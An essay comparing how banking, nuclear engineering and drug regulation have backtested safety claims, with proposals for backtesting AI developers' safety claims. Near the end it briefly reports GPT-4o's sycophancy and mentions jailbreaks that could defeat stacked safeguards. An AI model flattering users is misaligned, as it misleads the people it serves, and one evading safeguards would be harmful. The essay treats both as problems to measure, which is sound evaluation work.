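Banks, nuclear engineers and drug regulators made safety claims long before AI developers did, and researchers have compared many of those claims with later losses, accidents and side effects. Banking has the most formal system for doing this, because regulators require backtests and penalise banks that do badly on them.

### A loss limit that should hold on 99 days in 100

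A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies estimates every day how much it might lose the next day. The usual measure is **value at risk**, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators use it to decide how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses, so a bank that understates its risk saves money. A day when the bank loses more than its stated value at risk is called an exception.

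The Basle (now Basel) Committee, a group of banking regulators, set the rules for checking these limits in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The framework sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions over the past 250 trading days. A bank with 0–4 exceptions is in the green zone and faces no penalty. A bank with 5–9 is in the yellow zone, where its capital requirement normally rises unless it can show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where regulators presume that the model is faulty and raise the requirement by a third.

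A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions, this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, a total of 89.2%. A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck alone. The next table, calculated from the committee's figures, adds models that understate the risk.

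| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If the yellow zone began at six exceptions, a correct model would fall outside the green zone 4.1% of the time, but a model with twice the stated rate of exceptions would stay in it 62% of the time. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would reject few correct models and also accept few inaccurate ones. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, keeps the same boundaries and renames the yellow zone "amber".

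The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test in 1995. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, explains how it works. If a bank promised a rate of p and had x exceptions in T days, the observed rate is r = x/T and the test statistic is

2 × [x ln(r/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

This statistic is twice the difference between the binomial negative log-likelihoods of the predicted rate and the observed one. It is zero when the two rates match and grows as they move apart. If the model is correct, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Six exceptions in 250 days give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so seven are enough to reject the model at the 5% level.

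A year of data is often too little. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation that the test catches a bank whose true rate is 3% only 65% of the time with one year of data, and about 90% of the time with two. Such a bank would hold about 20% too little capital if its profits and losses followed a bell curve.

Both the zones and Kupiec's test count exceptions without regard to timing. Four exceptions in one week leave a bank in the green zone, even though they suggest its model reacts too slowly to new conditions. Statisticians therefore also check whether an exception on one day makes another more likely on the next.

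### What happened to the limits in calm markets and in crises

In calm markets, banks were usually too cautious. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks and found that losses exceeded the 1% limit on two days, when a correct limit would have been exceeded on 74. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) studied six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. On average, losses exceeded the banks' limits on fewer than 0.5% of days, but almost all of those days fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed.

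The same thing happened on a larger scale in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the VaR limit. After that, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%, with the exceptions bunched together. Yet over the full period, the exception rates at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. Checking only the long-run average would have passed models that were too cautious for years and then failed in the crisis.

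An average across banks can mislead in the same way. Chen and Zheng (2010) counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days at five Canadian banks during the crisis, close to the expected 43, but two of the banks accounted for 42 of the 47.

One cause was that the US banks updated their limits slowly. They estimated them from about three years of market history on average, which they refreshed about a month late. O'Brien and Szerszen compared these limits with those from a much simpler method that used only each bank's past profits and losses but reacted quickly to large swings. The simpler method also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster.

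Some banks may also have understated their risk deliberately. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied large banks in the US, Europe and Canada. Losses should exceed a correct limit an average of 0.63 times per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. After a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the limit 1.17 more times in the next quarter, as one would expect if banks short of capital understated their risk to reduce the capital they had to hold.

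Alternatively, a crisis might both reduce a bank's capital and make its model fail. To separate the explanations, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks that had just entered the yellow zone had already incurred much of the penalty for being there, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. In the next quarter, they had almost five times as many exceptions as banks just inside the green zone. This is good evidence that incentives matter, although a bank that has just had its fifth exception may also still be in the same turbulent market.

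The Covid pandemic led to a dispute over which failures should count. The largest US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each in the first quarter of 2020, enough to put a bank in the yellow zone within three months. Regulators excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March because they judged that extraordinary markets had caused them. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) supported this decision in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, finding that the best standard model they tried would have had six exceptions on a simple mix of shares and bonds. They estimated that banks would otherwise have needed $3.3 billion in extra capital. Regulators feared that such a requirement would make banks cut lending in a downturn.

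The comparison is a good reason not to punish the banks for poor modelling, but their claim still failed, because they had promised a limit that would hold on 99% of all days, including abnormal ones. A backtest of AI safety claims could treat an unforeseeable new attack the same way, by recording the failure and noting separately whether any other developer's safeguard would have withstood it.

The choice of outcome data also affects whether a backtest catches faulty models. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their limits against profits that included fees and commissions, which the limits did not cover. This steady income hid some trading losses and let faulty models pass. The current Basel rules require banks to count exceptions twice, once using actual profits and once using the profits they would have made if they had held their positions unchanged, and to use the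 higher count.

Even an accurate count of exceptions may be a poor guide to the harm people most want to avoid. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, argues that exceptions did not predict which banks would fail or get into distress in the financial crisis. In March 2020, the largest banks made money on trading overall despite their exceptions, because gains from trades during the day exceeded losses on what they already held.

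### The 1975 estimate of reactor accidents

Nuclear accidents are too rare for a yearly count, so engineers calculate their probability. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, work out which safety systems would have to fail as well, and combine the probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first to do this for whole power plants. Its central estimate was that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

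*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in the history of nuclear power, over about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The range depends on whether the three cores damaged at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. The observed rate is therefore between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, or four to ten times the 1975 estimate.

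Chance is a less likely explanation than error, but it is possible. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 events on average, with a 4% chance of three or more. The world's reactors have since passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident at a power plant, which raises that chance to about 8%. The observed accident rate peaks just after an accident, which is when many comparisons were made in 2011. Counting Fukushima as three events would lower the chance from 8% to 0.4%, but that calculation treats the three as independent, and a single earthquake and tsunami caused them all.

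Defenders of the study object that it covered only US reactors. Its engineers analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to about 100 American reactors of similar types. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without the strong containment building of a US plant, and neither Surry nor Peach Bottom faced a tsunami like the one at Fukushima. The estimate looks reasonable against the American record alone. US power reactors have had one such accident since 1975, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and have run for about 5,000 reactor-years in total. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time is 22%.

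One reply is that the objection applies better to Chernobyl than to Fukushima, whose damaged reactors were American-designed boiling-water reactors of the same general type as Peach Bottom. Another is that narrowing the scope leaves too little evidence to test the claim. Suppose the estimate covered only the two reactors the engineers studied, and each ran for 50 years. Even if the true risk were 100 times the estimate, there would be a 61% chance of no core damage at either. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts think reactors differ so much that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant. If they are right, nobody could ever confirm or refute a plant's estimate from its own record.

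Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that calculations of core damage frequency are biased low because they cannot account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused then flooded the backup generators. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, almost all studies comparing such calculations with accident records have found that the calculations dramatically underestimate the risk. AI developers who multiply the failure rates of several safeguards could make the same mistake if one jailbreak defeats them all.

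### Safety problems in 222 approved medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine when it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks. Downing, Shah and colleagues checked how often serious new risks came to light after approval in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017). They took all 222 new types of medicine that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. Because they started from the approvals, their sample includes medicines for which no serious new risk was found.

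HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports three withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications to doctors and the public. Together, these events affected 32% of the novel medicines studied.

The median time from approval to a medicine's first safety event was 4.2 years, and only a quarter of first events came within 2.5 years. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A trial of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000, and a six-month trial cannot reveal harm that takes two years to develop.

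Several features known on the day of approval went with more safety events:

- **Type of illness.** About 60% of psychiatric medicines had an event, compared with 21.4% of medicines for cancer and blood diseases.
- **Accelerated approval.** Medicines that the FDA approved early, on indirect evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of events.
- **Approval close to the FDA's deadline.** The rate was 1.9 times as high.
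- **Biologics.** Medicines made from living cells or organisms also had a higher rate.

Medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of events (0.46 times), so fast review was not a warning sign in itself. Perhaps the medicines with the clearest evidence got the quickest reviews, and difficult cases took until the deadline. The study can't show whether this is true, because the researchers did not assign medicines to fast or slow review. The features also need testing on medicines approved after 2010, because Downing and colleagues identified them from the same events that the features help to explain.

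The 32% may not be a failure rate. A new warning shows that the FDA did not know about a serious risk, or underestimated it, at approval. If the benefits still outweigh that risk, the approval was correct. Only three of the 222 medicines, or 1.4%, left the market for safety reasons. The 32% measures how often testing missed something important, and the 1.4% is closer to how often the decision to approve was wrong. Backtests of AI releases should report both rates. For example, the developer of a model that needed a new filter after six months missed a weakness but may still have been right to release the model.

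### Which of these conditions hold for AI

**Claims in a standard form** made banks easy to score, because every bank estimates the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding on the next trading day. AI developers could state claims about misbehaviour rates in a similar form. Each week, a developer might give a ceiling for each listed kind of misbehaviour, which the measured rate should exceed in only one week in 20. With 20 kinds, that would give about 1,000 claims a year, although many would fail together.

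Such a system could also cope with models that change every few months. A bank's trading positions change daily and it keeps revising its model, so 250 days of results test how well the bank forecasts its risk, not any one version of the model. Checking an AI developer's weekly ceilings against results would test its forecasting in the same way. Developers could still set their ceilings too high, even in a standard form. The Canadian banks with two exceptions in 7,354 days would pass any Basel test, yet their limits were far too high to be informative. A proper scoring rule would penalise excessive caution as well as overconfidence.

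Banking and medicine have **compulsory reporting**. Banks must count their exceptions, and drug companies must pass reports of serious side effects to the FDA. AI incident laws cover far fewer events and keep most reports confidential. Much of the bank data was confidential too, but researchers for the Canadian studies extracted the daily figures from graphs in the banks' annual reports. An AI developer could allow similar checks by publishing a chart of weekly misbehaviour rates, without releasing any conversations.

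A large set of comparable AI releases is harder to find. With 71 of 222 medicines affected, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 26% to 38%. If six of 20 AI releases had serious problems, the interval would be 12% to 54%. Developers have enough conversations to measure common misbehaviour precisely, but even millions of conversations with one model are evidence about only one release. Pooling releases from several companies would help only if the companies made similar claims and searched equally hard for failures.

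The short life of AI models makes this worse. If AI failures took as long to discover as drug side effects, most models would be out of use before anyone found their first serious problem. Some failures will appear much sooner, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did, but slow harms may take years to show. For those, it makes more sense to track what carries over between versions, such as a training method or a type of filter.

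None of the three fields has had to deal with attackers who study a safeguard and adapt to it. Even so, banks' limits failed when conditions changed, after looking too cautious for years. People looking for jailbreaks change the conditions on purpose, so a long clean record against old attacks is even weaker evidence about new ones.

Regulators could still build a record by treating each attack campaign as one trial, with a fixed budget and a new team free to invent its own methods. One campaign a month would take almost 21 years to produce the 250 results that a bank collects in a year. Ten campaigns a month would take about two years, or longer if the teams shared ideas.
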